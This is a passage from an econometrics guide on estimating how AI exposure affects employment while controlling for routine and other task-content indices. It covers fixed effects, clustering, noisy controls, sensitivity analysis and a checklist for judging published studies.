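Lambert and Schindler (2026) give a real example in *The Broken Ladder*, where the omitted variable is remote work. They used records of 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to study the share of hires going to junior workers. With generative AI exposure alone in the regression, one more standard deviation of exposure lowered that share by 1.34 percentage points from 2023 onwards. When they added exposure to remote work, the AI estimate shrank to −0.41 and the remote-work estimate was −1.42.

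The formula fits these numbers. Solving −1.34 = −0.41 − 1.42ρ gives a ρ of about 0.65, and their estimate for remote work alone, −1.69, implies almost the same correlation. But the formula holds whichever of the two variables is the cause. Preferring the joint estimate requires believing that remote work lowers junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler offer separate evidence for this from firms that advertised remote jobs. None of the five indices measures remote work, so a study of generative AI may need it as a sixth control.

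### Several periods

With data for many months or years, researchers usually give each occupation its own constant, called a fixed effect:

ln E(o,t) = a(o) + d(t) + β X(o) × Post(t) + Σ γ_k T_k(o) × Post(t) + e(o,t).

Here a(o) captures permanent differences in the size of occupations, d(t) captures changes common to all occupations in period t, and Post(t) is 1 after the technology arrives and 0 before. T_k(o) is the occupation's score on index k, and the sum runs over the five indices.

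The indices have to be multiplied by Post. An occupation's score is fixed, so a(o) absorbs it, and statistical software will drop an index entered on its own. Occupation fixed effects therefore control for task content only in the level of employment, even if a paper presents them as a full control. They don't remove the tendency of routine occupations to shrink from year to year, which is what the indices are meant to control for. With only two periods, subtracting the first from the second removes a(o) and gives the basic equation, where the indices appear without Post because the outcome is already a change.

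Adding more fixed effects doesn't necessarily help. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines a regression of employment growth in nine broad occupation groups on a country's AI hiring index multiplied by occupational exposure, with country-occupation, country-year and occupation-year fixed effects. But the hiring index partly follows the country's general hiring cycle, and exposed occupations do more cognitive and clerical work, which responds to that cycle differently. The cycle multiplied by an occupation's characteristics varies jointly by country, occupation and year, so the fixed effects don't absorb it, just as they wouldn't absorb a real displacement effect.

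An event study replaces Post with a separate indicator for each period:

ln E(o,t) = a(o) + d(t) + Σ β_τ X(o) × 1[t = τ] + Σ Σ γ_kτ T_k(o) × 1[t = τ] + e(o,t).

The term 1[t = τ] equals 1 in period τ and 0 otherwise. The regression omits a period before the shock as the base, and each β_τ measures how much the gap between more and less exposed occupations differs from the gap in that period, at equal task content. Lambert and Schindler use 2019, the last year before either remote work or generative AI spread. If the technology caused the gap to change, the estimates should stay near zero before it arrives.

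Each index also needs its own coefficient in every period. If the indices are interacted only with Post, the exposure estimates for the earlier years still contain the old decline in routine work, and the chart will show a trend that period-specific controls would have removed. Multiplying each index by a linear time trend uses fewer coefficients, but it assumes a steady decline. Gan found that an occupation one standard deviation higher in routine intensity had employment growth about 0.5 percent a year lower in 2019–2022, 1.6 percent lower in 2022–2024 and 0.6 percent lower in 2024–2025. A single trend would fit none of those periods well. With five indices and eight periods besides the base, the flexible version adds 40 coefficients, which several hundred occupations can support.

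### Workers and commuting zones

Survey data on individuals allow the outcome to be a person's employment or wage. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) uses a common form of the equation, with 2022 as the year before the shock and 2023 and 2024 as the years after. Adding the indices gives

y(i,o,s,t) = a(o) + g(s) + d(t) + β X(o) × Post(t) + Σ γ_k T_k(o) × Post(t) + demographic controls + e(i,o,s,t)

for person i in occupation o, state s and year t. Because people can change occupation in response to the technology, the groups being compared may change too. Data that follow the same people avoid this, because each person keeps the scores of the pre-shock occupation and a constant for each person replaces a(o).

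A long difference, the change over several years taken in one step, also works for individual workers. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) relates each worker's wage growth from 2012 to 2019 to the AI exposure of the occupation. It also controls for the occupation's main type of task, chosen from five categories much like the five indices, and multiplies exposure by that type. The controls remove general wage trends in each type of work from the estimate, while the products let the effect of exposure differ between, for example, analytical and clerical jobs.

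For commuting zones, the equation follows from the occupational one. Let s(z,o) be the share of zone z's workers who were in occupation o before the shock. If each occupation grows at the same rate everywhere apart from local accidents, the zone's growth is the average of its occupations' growth rates, weighted by those shares. Averaging both sides of the basic equation gives

growth(z) = a + β X(z) + Σ γ_k T_k(z) + e(z), where X(z) = Σ s(z,o) X(o) and T_k(z) = Σ s(z,o) T_k(o).

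Exposure and controls must use the same shares from the same year. If exposure uses shares from 2019 and the indices use shares from 2000, the controls describe an earlier workforce and leave part of the bias in place. The zone's β also includes what displaced workers do next, and many find other work in the same zone, so it need not equal the occupational β.

Some technologies spread by industry, so a commuting zone's exposure depends on its mix of industries. This can weaken the link between exposure and task content. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) report that a zone's exposure to industrial robots has a correlation of only 0.28 with its share of routine jobs, and 0.11 once they hold other local characteristics constant. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving out the routine share should change their robot estimate little unless employment in zones with many routine jobs changed very differently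 for other reasons. Occupational measures of AI exposure give no similar reason to expect a small bias.

### Straight lines, bins and occupational families

The basic equation assumes that each index has the same effect at every point on its scale. If computers cut employment only in the most routine fifth of occupations, a straight line spreads that loss across the whole scale and predicts too small a decline for data entry keyers. Keyers are also highly exposed to AI, so the regression attributes the rest of their decline to AI.

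Bins avoid the assumption that each index has a linear effect. The researcher sorts occupations into fifths on each index and gives each fifth its own indicator variable, omitting one fifth as the base. Five indices then take 20 coefficients instead of five, which is manageable with 400 occupations but too many with 50 regions. Lambert and Schindler tested their remote-work control this way, replacing a linear term with two groups and eventually ten. A single indicator for above-median remote work made the AI estimate statistically insignificant, whereas the remote-work estimate hardly changed however finely they divided AI exposure.

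Occupational-family fixed effects are a stricter control. They are indicator variables for the major groups in the official classification, such as office support or computing, and in panel data they are multiplied by Post. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, uses them to compare occupations only within the same family.

Including effects for occupation families can change the results sharply. In Gan's regressions, the coefficient on first-version work (tasks that produce a draft or an estimate) was −0.70 with routine intensity and exposure to interest rates as controls, and −0.14, no longer significant, with family effects. The coefficient on the share of tasks AI can do also lost its significance. Most of the pattern was therefore a difference between families such as office support, education and health. Slow-moving trends in those families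 may have produced it. But family effects would also remove any loss of employment that AI caused across office support as a whole, so the regression results fit either explanation.

For most studies of AI, the five indices belong in the main estimate and family effects in a second column. An estimate that holds in both columns is much more convincing than one that holds only in the first, which depends on differences between families that the researcher has to defend.

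The estimate also depends on which occupations are included. When Gan used all occupations instead of only white-collar ones, the coefficient on the share of tasks AI can do went from −0.50 to 0.02. Manual and service jobs have low exposure, and other factors affected their employment after 2019. Dropping them is in effect adding a control, so researchers who do this should report the estimate with and without them.

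### Weights and standard errors

Without weights, an occupation of 2,000 people counts as much as one of two million. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) weights by employment in the base period so that its estimates describe the average exposed worker instead of the average exposed occupation. Readers usually want the estimate for workers. Like the employment weights used to build the indices, the regression weights must come from before the shock.

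Weighting can change the estimates, however. When Gan weighted by 2019 employment, the coefficient on the share of tasks AI can do shrank by about half, from −0.47 to −0.24, while the one on first-version work grew in size from −0.70 to −0.91. A large gap between weighted and unweighted results usually means that the effect differs between large and small occupations, or that a few very large ones dominate the weighted estimate. Dropping the smallest tenth of occupations moved the coefficient on the share of tasks AI can do to −0.38, so small occupations accounted for only part of the difference.

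Standard errors raise a separate problem, because everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score. A file of a million workers in 400 occupations holds 400 different values of exposure, and anything that happens to one occupation affects all its workers together. Clustering by occupation allows for this by treating errors within an occupation as related. For groups of equal size n whose members' errors have correlation r, ignoring it understates the standard error by a factor of about

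√[1 + (n − 1) r].

With 2,500 workers in each occupation and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 5.1, so an apparent t-statistic of 8 is really about 1.6. Clustering only by state would miss a shock that hit programmers in every state at once, which is why Lambert and Schindler cluster by both occupation and state.

Even clustering by occupation can be too fine. If most of the variation lies between occupation families, a shock to all of computing counts once, however many computer occupations the file contains. Gan therefore clustered by the ten white-collar families. Ordinary methods work badly with so few clusters, so Gan used a wild-cluster bootstrap, which flips the signs of the errors family by family, in all 1,024 possible combinations, and checks how often chance alone would produce so strong a result. The p-value for the share of tasks AI can do rose from below 0.01 to 0.041.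 The AI hiring regressions in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* effectively had fewer than five clusters, and allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.16.

Regional regressions have a similar problem. Two zones a thousand miles apart with the same mix of occupations will share the same errors, and clustering by state doesn't account for this. Lambert and Schindler also average exposure across occupations in their firm-level estimates. To calculate standard errors, they convert the data back to one row per detailed occupation and cluster by broad occupation.

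### Controls from before the shock

A control that the technology has changed absorbs part of the technology's effect, as the current routine score would for the firm that cut 30 of its 60 clerks. Suppose that a standard deviation of AI exposure reduces a firm's employment by 5 percent. Two points of this come from general cuts. The other three come from dismissing clerks, which also lowers the firm's routine cognitive score by 0.5. If each point of change in the score goes with a 6 percent change in employment, the total is

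−0.02 + 0.06 × (−0.5) = −0.05.

A regression that controls for the change in the score compares firms that cut their clerical share equally. Its estimate of −0.02 therefore leaves out the clerical jobs lost because of the technology. Controls for the current education of the workforce or its current mix of occupations fail for the same reason.

New O*NET ratings of the occupation itself cause a different error, which can have the opposite sign. Let T₀ be the routine score before the shock and T₁ = T₀ + θX the score afterwards, with θ negative because AI took over routine tasks in exposed occupations. The old decline depended on T₀, with effect γ. Controlling for T₁ instead gives an exposure coefficient of β − γθ. With β = −0.02, γ = −0.03 and θ = −0.2, that is −0.026. Because the exposed jobs now look less routine than they were, the regression attributes too little of their losses to the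 old decline and too much to AI. The sign of the error depends on γ and θ, and the researcher seldom knows θ.

In their study of automation and wages from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues include a control of this type in some regressions. It holds constant the observed growth or decline of each group's industries. Because automation itself caused some of those shifts, they warn that these estimates exclude any effect that worked through the changing mix of industries. In their case, adding the control barely changed the coefficient on tasks lost to automation, from −1.19 to −1.18. That is reassuring, but checking a control this way requires running the regression both with and without it.

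Their study also shows when the indices should not be used as controls. They measure a group's losses by combining automation in its industries with its share of the routine work in those industries in 1980. They define routine jobs as the top third of occupations on the Acemoglu–Autor measure. Because routine content is part of the exposure measure, controlling for it would remove much of the variation they want to use.

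A milder overlap can occur even with old data. When Gan replaced the original routine control with one rebuilt from the Acemoglu–Autor scales, the coefficient on first-version work shrank from −0.70 to −0.45. The rebuilt control subtracts non-routine activities, some of which involve the judging and checking that Gan treats as the opposite of first-version work. The change may therefore be partly a correction and partly a loss of what Gan wanted to measure.

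Pre-shock shares matter for regional exposure too. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, measures a commuting zone's exposure from its 2010 mix of industries and the share of firms in each industry that use AI. By 2010, zones that had adopted computers and robots early were also likely to adopt AI, and their industries already reflected the earlier technologies. Huang therefore uses 1990 industry shares, together with European adoption rates, as an instrument, a variable that predicts exposure but should not respond to recent local events. The regressions also control for robots and import competition over the same period.

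Exposure measures can have the same problem as controls. Gan's usage data from Anthropic begin in December 2024, partway through the 2022–2025 period over which the employment outcome is measured. If occupations that were losing staff turned to AI to cope, usage would be partly a result of the decline in employment.

### What variation is left

The exposure coefficient in a regression with controls depends only on the part of exposure that the controls cannot predict. This result, known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, gives a way to see which occupations produce an estimate. The researcher regresses exposure on the five indices, using the same weights and fixed effects as in the main regression, and keeps the residual, X̃(o). This step is called residualizing. Without weights, the estimate is then

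β = Σ X̃(o) y(o) / Σ X̃(o)²,

which is exactly the coefficient from the full regression. Occupations with a positive residual act as the treated group and those with a negative one as the comparison group. An occupation whose exposure is just what its scores predict contributes almost nothing.

The table uses invented scores for eight occupations of equal size. It has only two indices, and each score is 1 or −1, to keep the arithmetic simple.

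| Occupation | Routine cognitive | Non-routine analytical | Exposure | Predicted exposure | Residual | Share of remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 13.6% |
| Mail sorters | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 4.9% |
| Credit analysts | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 13.6% |
| Laboratory technologists | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.35 | 26.6% |
| Software developers | −1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 26.6% |
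| Surgeons | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 13.6% |
| Hairdressers | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.5% |
| Roofers | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.5% |

The controls leave about 64 percent of the variation in exposure unexplained. Roofers' exposure is far below average, so they would be an important part of the comparison group without the controls, but they get very little weight once the controls are included. Keyers and developers have the same exposure, but developers get twice as much weight because their scores make their exposure harder to predict.

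Exposure measures differ considerably in how much of their variation remains after controlling for task content. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), existing measures of task and skill content explain only 2 to 11 percent of the variation in an occupational ranking derived from share prices. Among white-collar occupations, Gan found almost no correlation (−0.07) between routine intensity and the share of tasks AI can do, so controlling for routine intensity alone removes little of the variation in that share. Adding the analytical and interpersonal indices may remove more. A large remainder does not show that a measure is good, since random numbers would also keep nearly all their variation.

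The variation left in an exposure measure after adding controls can also predict nothing. When Lambert and Schindler removed the part of AI exposure that remote-work exposure could predict, the remainder had a small, insignificant or wrong-signed relationship with junior hiring. When they did the reverse, remote-work exposure remained a strong predictor.

In studies of generative AI, the treated group after residualizing consists mostly of people who do analytical or clerical work on a computer, such as programmers, credit analysts, technical writers and keyers. The comparison group has similar scores but does work that needs hands, equipment or patients, such as surgeons, laboratory staff and mail sorters. But hospitals may have been hiring after the pandemic while software firms were cutting back, and the regression would attribute that difference to AI. Gan makes a similar point about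 first-version work, where rising demand for health, education and regulated professional services could explain the same figures.

Listing the twenty largest residuals in each direction takes a few lines of code and shows which occupations the study is comparing. If most of the positive ones are in computing and most of the negative ones in health care, the estimate is a comparison of two industries. Occupational family effects would remove that comparison and leave pairs such as keyers and mail sorters, which are in the same family and differ mainly in whether the material they process is already on a screen.

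## Checking whether the control works

A study can enter the indices correctly and still fail to remove the older trends from its exposure estimate. The scores may be too noisy, or exposure may be so closely correlated with them that few useful comparisons remain. Workers may do different tasks from the ones O*NET rated, or another shock may have reached the exposed occupations at the same time. Each problem leaves signs in the results, often in the published tables.

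### Noise in the scores

An O*NET rating is the average answer of a group of workers, usually 20 to 40 per occupation (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel 2020, *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*). Suppose that answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 within an occupation and that the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 across occupations. With 25 respondents, the sampling error in each average has a standard deviation of 0.2. True differences between occupations then make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 90 percent, of the variance in the ratings. This proportion is the measure's reliability, λ.

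An index is probably less reliable than a single rating, because its three or four scales only approximate an idea such as following explicit rules. Comparing measures from different sources gives a rough sense of how much less. *Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2009) compares a worker survey with composites of O*NET ratings. With survey answers averaged by occupation, six of the survey measures had correlations between 0.62 and 0.82 with the O*NET versions. Routine work was the exception. Among individual workers, the question about short, repetitive tasks had a correlation of 0.36 with O*NET's routine manual score and −0.22 with its routine cognitive score. Random error would only pull a correlation towards zero, so the negative one fits the earlier point that workers call tedious jobs repetitive.

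Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, derive how much bias a noisy control leaves behind. In the earlier equation y = βX + γT + e, exposure X and true task content T are standardized and have a correlation of ρ, and leaving out T adds γρ to the estimate. Suppose the researcher has only T + m, where the error m is unrelated to everything else and has variance (1 − λ)/λ. Exposure already predicts a share ρ² of the variation in T, so the control can help only through the other 1 − ρ². The share of the bias that remains is the share of noise in the part of the control that exposure cannot predict:

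[(1 − λ)/λ] / [(1 − ρ²) + (1 − λ)/λ] = (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

The remaining bias is therefore

γρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

With γ = −0.03, ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, the bias is about −0.007 with the index as a control and −0.018 without it. If the technology's true effect is −0.020, the estimate is therefore −0.027 with the index and −0.038 without it. Noise makes up 30 percent of the variance in the index, but 40 percent of the bias remains, and that share rises as exposure and task content become more closely related.

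| Reliability of the index | Bias remaining when ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 15% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 40% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 61% | 84% |

A researcher who can put a plausible range on λ can correct for the noise. The observed correlation between exposure and the noisy index, r, equals ρ√λ, so the share of the bias that remains is also (1 − λ)/(1 − r²). In the example r is 0.50, which gives 0.3/0.75, or 40 percent. The index therefore removed 60 percent of the bias, which moved the estimate by 0.0108. The whole bias is 0.0108/0.6 = 0.018 in size, and adding this to −0.038 recovers the true −0.020. Errors-in-variables routines in statistical software make the same correction for several indices at once.

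The other remedy is to use a second measure of the same kind of work as an instrument for the first. This works only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Errors in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* could have carried over to the 2002 release of O*NET. Consoli, Marin and colleagues (2023) note in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics* that the analysts who scored that release used the Dictionary as a reference. Later releases rest mostly on workers' own answers, so they are safer to pair with the Dictionary.

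### Why a stable estimate proves little

An estimate may barely move when a control is added because the control is very noisy. Many studies add controls one group at a time and treat a stable estimate as evidence that nothing important is missing. If only a tenth of the variance in the index were true task content, adding the index to the regression above would move the estimate from −0.038 to −0.037. The researcher would conclude that the decline of routine work had nothing to do with the result, although that decline accounts for nearly half of it.

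Pei and colleagues recommend a balancing test for such a variable, in which the researcher regresses the noisy index on exposure and checks whether the slope is zero. Noise in an outcome makes the slope less precise but does not pull it towards zero, whereas noise in a control shrinks the control's own coefficient. Pei and colleagues calculated how often each test would detect a real problem with 100 observations, when noise made up 85 percent of the variation in the control that exposure could not predict. Comparing the estimates with and without the control detected the problem at most about 65 percent of the time, while the balancing test detected it almost always once the true relationship was strong.

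The test is more informative for measures that the study leaves out. It is of little use for the five indices, since everybody expects AI exposure to be related to task content. The researcher can regress the 1977 Dictionary's routine score or Deming's routine measure on exposure and the five indices. If exposure still predicts the omitted measure, the indices have missed some of the routine work that goes with exposure.

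After a failed test, adding the omitted measure may not fix the problem, because that measure may be just as noisy. Pei and colleagues treat a change in the estimate as a warning about the research design and caution against assuming that the second estimate is right. Passing the test gives limited reassurance, because no balancing test can include unmeasured variables, which Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) identify as the dangerous ones in *Making sense of sensitivity*.

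Readers should also be careful when comparing two columns of a table by eye. The estimates come from the same data and tend to move together, so their difference can have a much smaller standard error than either estimate. Two estimates with overlapping confidence intervals may still differ significantly, and a formal test of the difference is easy to run.

### When exposure and task content overlap

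If the indices predict exposure well, the regression has little variation left from which to estimate its effect. The usual measure of this is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² comes from regressing exposure on the five indices. If they explain 80 percent of exposure, the VIF is 5. The standard error is then √5, or about 2.2, times what it would be if exposure were unrelated to the indices. In practice the increase is often smaller, because the indices also explain some of the variation in employment growth.

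A standard error that jumps when the indices enter is usually a sign that they are strongly correlated with exposure. The estimate may also swing when the researcher drops a handful of occupations. Removing the indices brings back the small standard error but biases the estimate. Suppose the true effect is −0.020 and a single index with an effect of −0.03 explains 80 percent of the variation in exposure, so that the correlation between them is 0.89. With the index, the estimate centres on −0.020 with a standard error of 0.011, and a typical 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.042 to 0.002. Without it, the estimate centres on −0.047 with a standard error of 0.005. That result is highly significant, but its interval runs from −0.057 to −0.037 and excludes the true effect.

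The wide interval is appropriate because the data contain few occupations with similar task content but different exposure. More detailed occupation codes help if they separate jobs with different exposure. More months of payroll data help much less, because each occupation keeps the same exposure score throughout. An exposure measure that varies among similar jobs, or between firms that did and did not adopt the technology, adds new comparisons.

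Only the VIF for exposure matters here. Overlap among the controls, such as that between the two manual indices, does not widen the standard error on exposure, so it is not a reason to drop any of them.

### Scores built from the same ratings

Most AI exposure measures start from O*NET, as the five indices do. One widely used score rates how much a language model could speed up each task on O*NET's lists. Another, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), links advances in AI to O*NET's ratings of the abilities each occupation requires. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* reports a correlation of 0.833 between the two scores across 780 occupations, and warns that they are not independent sources. Getting the same result with both is therefore at most a weak replication.

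The shared source is also a problem for the control. AIOE uses the ratings for manual dexterity and spatial orientation, which also make up half of the non-routine manual index. If O*NET's analysts rated dexterity too low in some occupation, that occupation would look both more exposed to AI and less manual than it really is. The formula for the remaining bias assumes that errors in the index are unrelated to exposure. If they are related, the bias can be larger or smaller than the formula implies, and the researcher usually cannot tell which.

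By the same algebra, a single index with a reliability of 0.7 cannot explain more than 70 percent of the variation in exposure if its errors are unrelated to those in the exposure score. A higher figure is a warning sign, because either the index is more reliable than the researcher thought or it shares errors with the exposure score.

Researchers can address this by taking one of the two measures from a source other than O*NET. The control could come from worker surveys or job adverts, and the exposure measure from records of how people actually use AI. Such records are seldom fully separate from O*NET, though. Anthropic's measure, for example, counts only O*NET tasks that earlier raters had judged feasible for a language model.

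### Differences among workers in the same occupation

The indices assign the same scores to everyone in an occupation, so they miss differences between workers within it. Autor and Handel measured these differences among 928 workers in 91 occupations, each with at least five respondents, and combined the answers into three scales. Occupation explained 48 percent of the variation in "Data" (reading, mathematics, problem solving and supervising others), 33 percent in "People" (contact with customers, suppliers and trainees) and 54 percent in "Things" (physical and repetitive work). Roughly half or more of the variation in each scale was therefore between workers in the same occupation.

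Some of the differences between workers' answers must be error, so Autor and Handel checked whether those differences predicted pay. Within the same occupation, workers one standard deviation higher on the Data scale earned about 8 percent more, and those one standard deviation higher on the Things scale earned about 13 percent less. If the differences were only error, they would not predict wages. The survey has about ten respondents in the average occupation, however, so it provides little information about any particular job.

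These differences bias a regression less than it might seem, because AI exposure is also an occupational average. The gap between a worker's tasks and the occupation's average is therefore unrelated to exposure and becomes part of the error term. This holds only if the sample represents the whole occupation. A study of workers aged 22 to 25, such as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, may not meet this condition, because young workers' tasks may differ systematically from those of their older colleagues. If junior accountants do most of the routine bookkeeping, the occupation's score understates how routine their work is. If such gaps are larger in exposed occupations, some of the longer-running decline in routine junior work will look like an effect of AI.

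Estimating the regression separately by age group lets the effect of routine work differ for young workers, but it does not correct their task scores. To correct the scores, a researcher needs task measures by occupation and age, from a worker survey or from adverts for junior positions, collected before the technology spread.

### Jobs that change while their scores stay fixed

Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, counted task words in 7.8 million job adverts from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Between 1950 and 2000, words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per 1,000 words of advert text. Changes within occupations accounted for 88 percent of the total change in tasks, and employment moving between occupations accounted for the rest. The share within occupations was the same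 when they used individual job titles instead of six-digit occupations, so finer occupation codes do not capture these changes.

The job adverts for machinists show how tasks can change within an occupation. They almost never mentioned computer-controlled machine tools before 1980 but commonly did by the 1990s. Over the last two decades, words for routine manual work fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000, while words for analytical work nearly doubled. A fixed score would assign machinists the same task content in 1975 and 1995.

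Consoli and colleagues got a much smaller figure. They matched four ratings from the Dictionary to similar ones in O*NET and followed 322 occupations from 1980 to 2010. Changes within occupations explained 37 percent of the fall in routine task intensity over the whole period and 67 percent in the 1990s. The two studies cover different decades and different jobs. Adverts in big-city newspapers under-represent production and construction work. Consoli and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings have a floor, so the ratings of professional jobs that already had little routine content could hardly fall further. Occupational ratings also change slowly, partly because the agencies that produced them did not update every entry. The true share probably lies between the two figures.

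Freeman and colleagues compared workers' O*NET ratings from around 2005 and 2015 for 371 occupations that employed about 60 percent of workers. For 222 of 244 questionnaire items, the change within occupations was larger than the change from employment shifting between occupations. Most changes were modest. The share of workers who described their job as highly automated fell from 17.4 to 14.3 percent, and the share who reported a lot of freedom to make decisions fell from 71.5 to 66.8 percent.

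Freeman and colleagues also found that an occupation's degree of automation in 2005 explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how its employment share changed by 2015. Repetitiveness explained even less. If the indices predicted growth that poorly, leaving them out would cause little bias. But the result concerns single items rather than the indices, and changes in employment shares depend heavily on a few very large occupations. A researcher can check this by regressing pre-technology employment growth on the five indices. If the indices explain almost nothing, adding them to the main regression is a weak test of the exposure estimate.

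Generative AI may be speeding up these changes. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to extract the tasks in each posting and classify whether generative AI could substantially shorten them. Average exposure to generative AI has fallen. From late 2023 onwards, 52 percent of the fall came from employers hiring for different jobs, 39.5 percent from changes in the tasks listed for the same kind of job, and 8.5 percent from the two together. Among senior positions, the shift in hiring accounted for about 71 percent of the fall. Exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause.

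Ratings collected before the technology arrived keep this redesign out of the control, but they may miss changes that took place between the rating and the technology's arrival. If exposed occupations were already moving away from routine work, an old score overstates their routine content. The regression then overstates the decline due to the older trend and understates the loss due to AI. With γ = −0.03 and a score that is 0.2 too high for each standard deviation of exposure, a true effect of −0.020 is estimated as −0.014.

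One remedy is to build the indices from two releases before the shock, several years apart, and add the change between them as a control. This change is worth including because Consoli and colleagues found that, among equally routine occupations, employment grew faster in those that moved furthest away from routine work. However, the change in a rating contains the sampling error of both surveys, so this control will be noisier than the indices.

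### Other shocks at the same time

Controlling for the five indices cannot remove the effect of a shock unrelated to the kinds of work they measure. The standard check is a placebo test, which runs the same regression on a period before the technology existed. A study of generative AI could relate employment growth from 2015 to 2019 to AI exposure and task scores from around 2015. ChatGPT had not been released then, so an estimated exposure effect well away from zero must reflect something else.

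A statistically insignificant placebo estimate does not always rule out a large earlier trend. Suppose the main estimate is −0.020 and the placebo, over a period of the same length, is −0.008 with a standard error of 0.006. The placebo's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.020 to 0.004, so the earlier trend could be as large as the whole effect attributed to AI. Authors should report the interval and compare it with the main estimate.

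Placebo periods can reveal slow trends but not shocks that arrive together with the technology. Interest rates rose in 2022, technology firms reversed their pandemic hiring, and remote work spread, all at nearly the same time as generative AI. To test the role of interest rates, a researcher can check whether AI-exposed occupations also did badly when rates rose between 2015 and 2018. If the data identify industries, including a separate effect for each industry in each period restricts the comparison to people in the same industry, such as programmers and building managers in banking. Controlling directly for the rival shock is better still, if a measure of it exists.

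### How strong an omitted variable would have to be

Sensitivity measures ask how much an unmeasured variable could change the result. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, uses both the movement of the estimate and the movement of R², the share of variation in the outcome that the regression explains. A control that barely moves the estimate is reassuring only if it also explains much of the outcome. In its simplest form, the adjusted estimate is

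β* = β_c − δ (β_u − β_c) × (R_max − R_c) / (R_c − R_u).

Here β_u and R_u are the estimate and R² without the controls, and β_c and R_c are the same with them. R_max is the R² the regression would have if it included every relevant variable. δ measures how strongly the missing variables are related to exposure compared with the included ones. Oster suggests δ = 1 and R_max = 1.3 × R_c. She chose 1.3 because about 90 percent of results from a sample of randomized experiments survive it. Only about 45 percent of the non-randomized results she collected from leading economics journals do.

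In the example with λ = 0.7, suppose the indices raise R² from 0.20 to 0.25 while the estimate moves from −0.038 to −0.027. R_max is 0.325, so R² could still rise by 1.5 times as much as it already has, and the adjusted estimate is about −0.011. The true effect of −0.020 lies between −0.011 and −0.027. With the nearly useless index, the estimate looked stable because it moved only from −0.038 to −0.037, but R² also rose by only half a percentage point, so Oster's formula gives an adjusted estimate of roughly −0.02.

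The suggested value of δ is a convention, and some omitted variables may be more closely tied to exposure than the indices are. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that older methods of this kind can mislead when the controls are correlated with the omitted variables. The five indices almost certainly are, because task content is related to industry, pay and education.

Cinelli and Hazlett measure the strength of a missing variable by the share of remaining variation it would have to explain. Their robustness value needs only the estimate's ordinary t-statistic, without clustering, and the degrees of freedom:

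RV = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f² = t² / df.

With 400 occupations, seven coefficients and a t-statistic of 4, the robustness value is 0.18. An omitted variable that explained 18 percent of the remaining variation in both exposure and employment growth would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero, but one that explained less than 18 percent of each would not. With a t-statistic of 2, the robustness value is about 0.10.

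Whether 18 percent is a lot depends on what could be missing, and the observed indices offer a comparison. If routine cognitive content explains 5 percent of the remaining variation in exposure and in growth, an omitted variable would have to explain several times as much of both. Cinelli and Hazlett show that such raw comparisons can mislead, because leaving out the variable also distorts the figures for the observed control. Their free R package, sensemakr, calculates proper bounds. Neither method shows whether such a variable exists, so the author still has to name candidates, such as interest-rate sensitivity, and argue about how much they could explain.

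### Reporting many specifications

A study of AI and employment involves many choices, and a researcher can defend more than one option for most of them. *Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks*, an online textbook chapter, recommends estimating the result for every reasonable combination, which is called a specification curve or multiverse analysis. For example, two exposure measures, three sets of task controls, two weighting schemes, two samples and two base years give 48 regressions. The researcher plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one.

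The most important result is which choice moves the estimates. If all the large negative estimates use a single routine score, and using the five indices instead brings them close to zero, the reader learns far more from that than from the average of the 48 estimates. The proportion of significant results is a poor summary because the regressions share the same data. Agreement among the specifications also doesn't show that they are right, since they may all omit the same variable.

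*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* shows how such agreement can mislead, although its outcome is a score for bad working conditions instead of employment. Higher AI exposure went with better conditions whether or not the regression weighted occupations by employment, and in every arrangement of the score's items that the author tried. With equal weights, dropping each of the 22 major occupational groups in turn left the coefficient on language-model exposure between −0.369 and −0.320. None of these checks tested the main rival explanation, physically demanding work. Adding a control for it cut the coefficient from −0.343 to −0.093 in a fixed sample of occupations.

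### A checklist for published studies

- **Dates.** Do the task ratings, employment weights and occupation shares all come from before the technology spread?
- **Form.** Do all five indices enter separately, or does the study test the single score it uses instead? If it follows occupations over several periods, does each index have its own effect in each period?
- **Overlap.** How much of the variation in exposure do the indices explain, and which occupations supply the rest?
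- **Movement.** When the indices enter, what happens to the estimate, its standard error and R²? An estimate that stays put while R² hardly rises is weak evidence.
- **Source.** Does at least one check use a task or exposure measure that does not come from O*NET?
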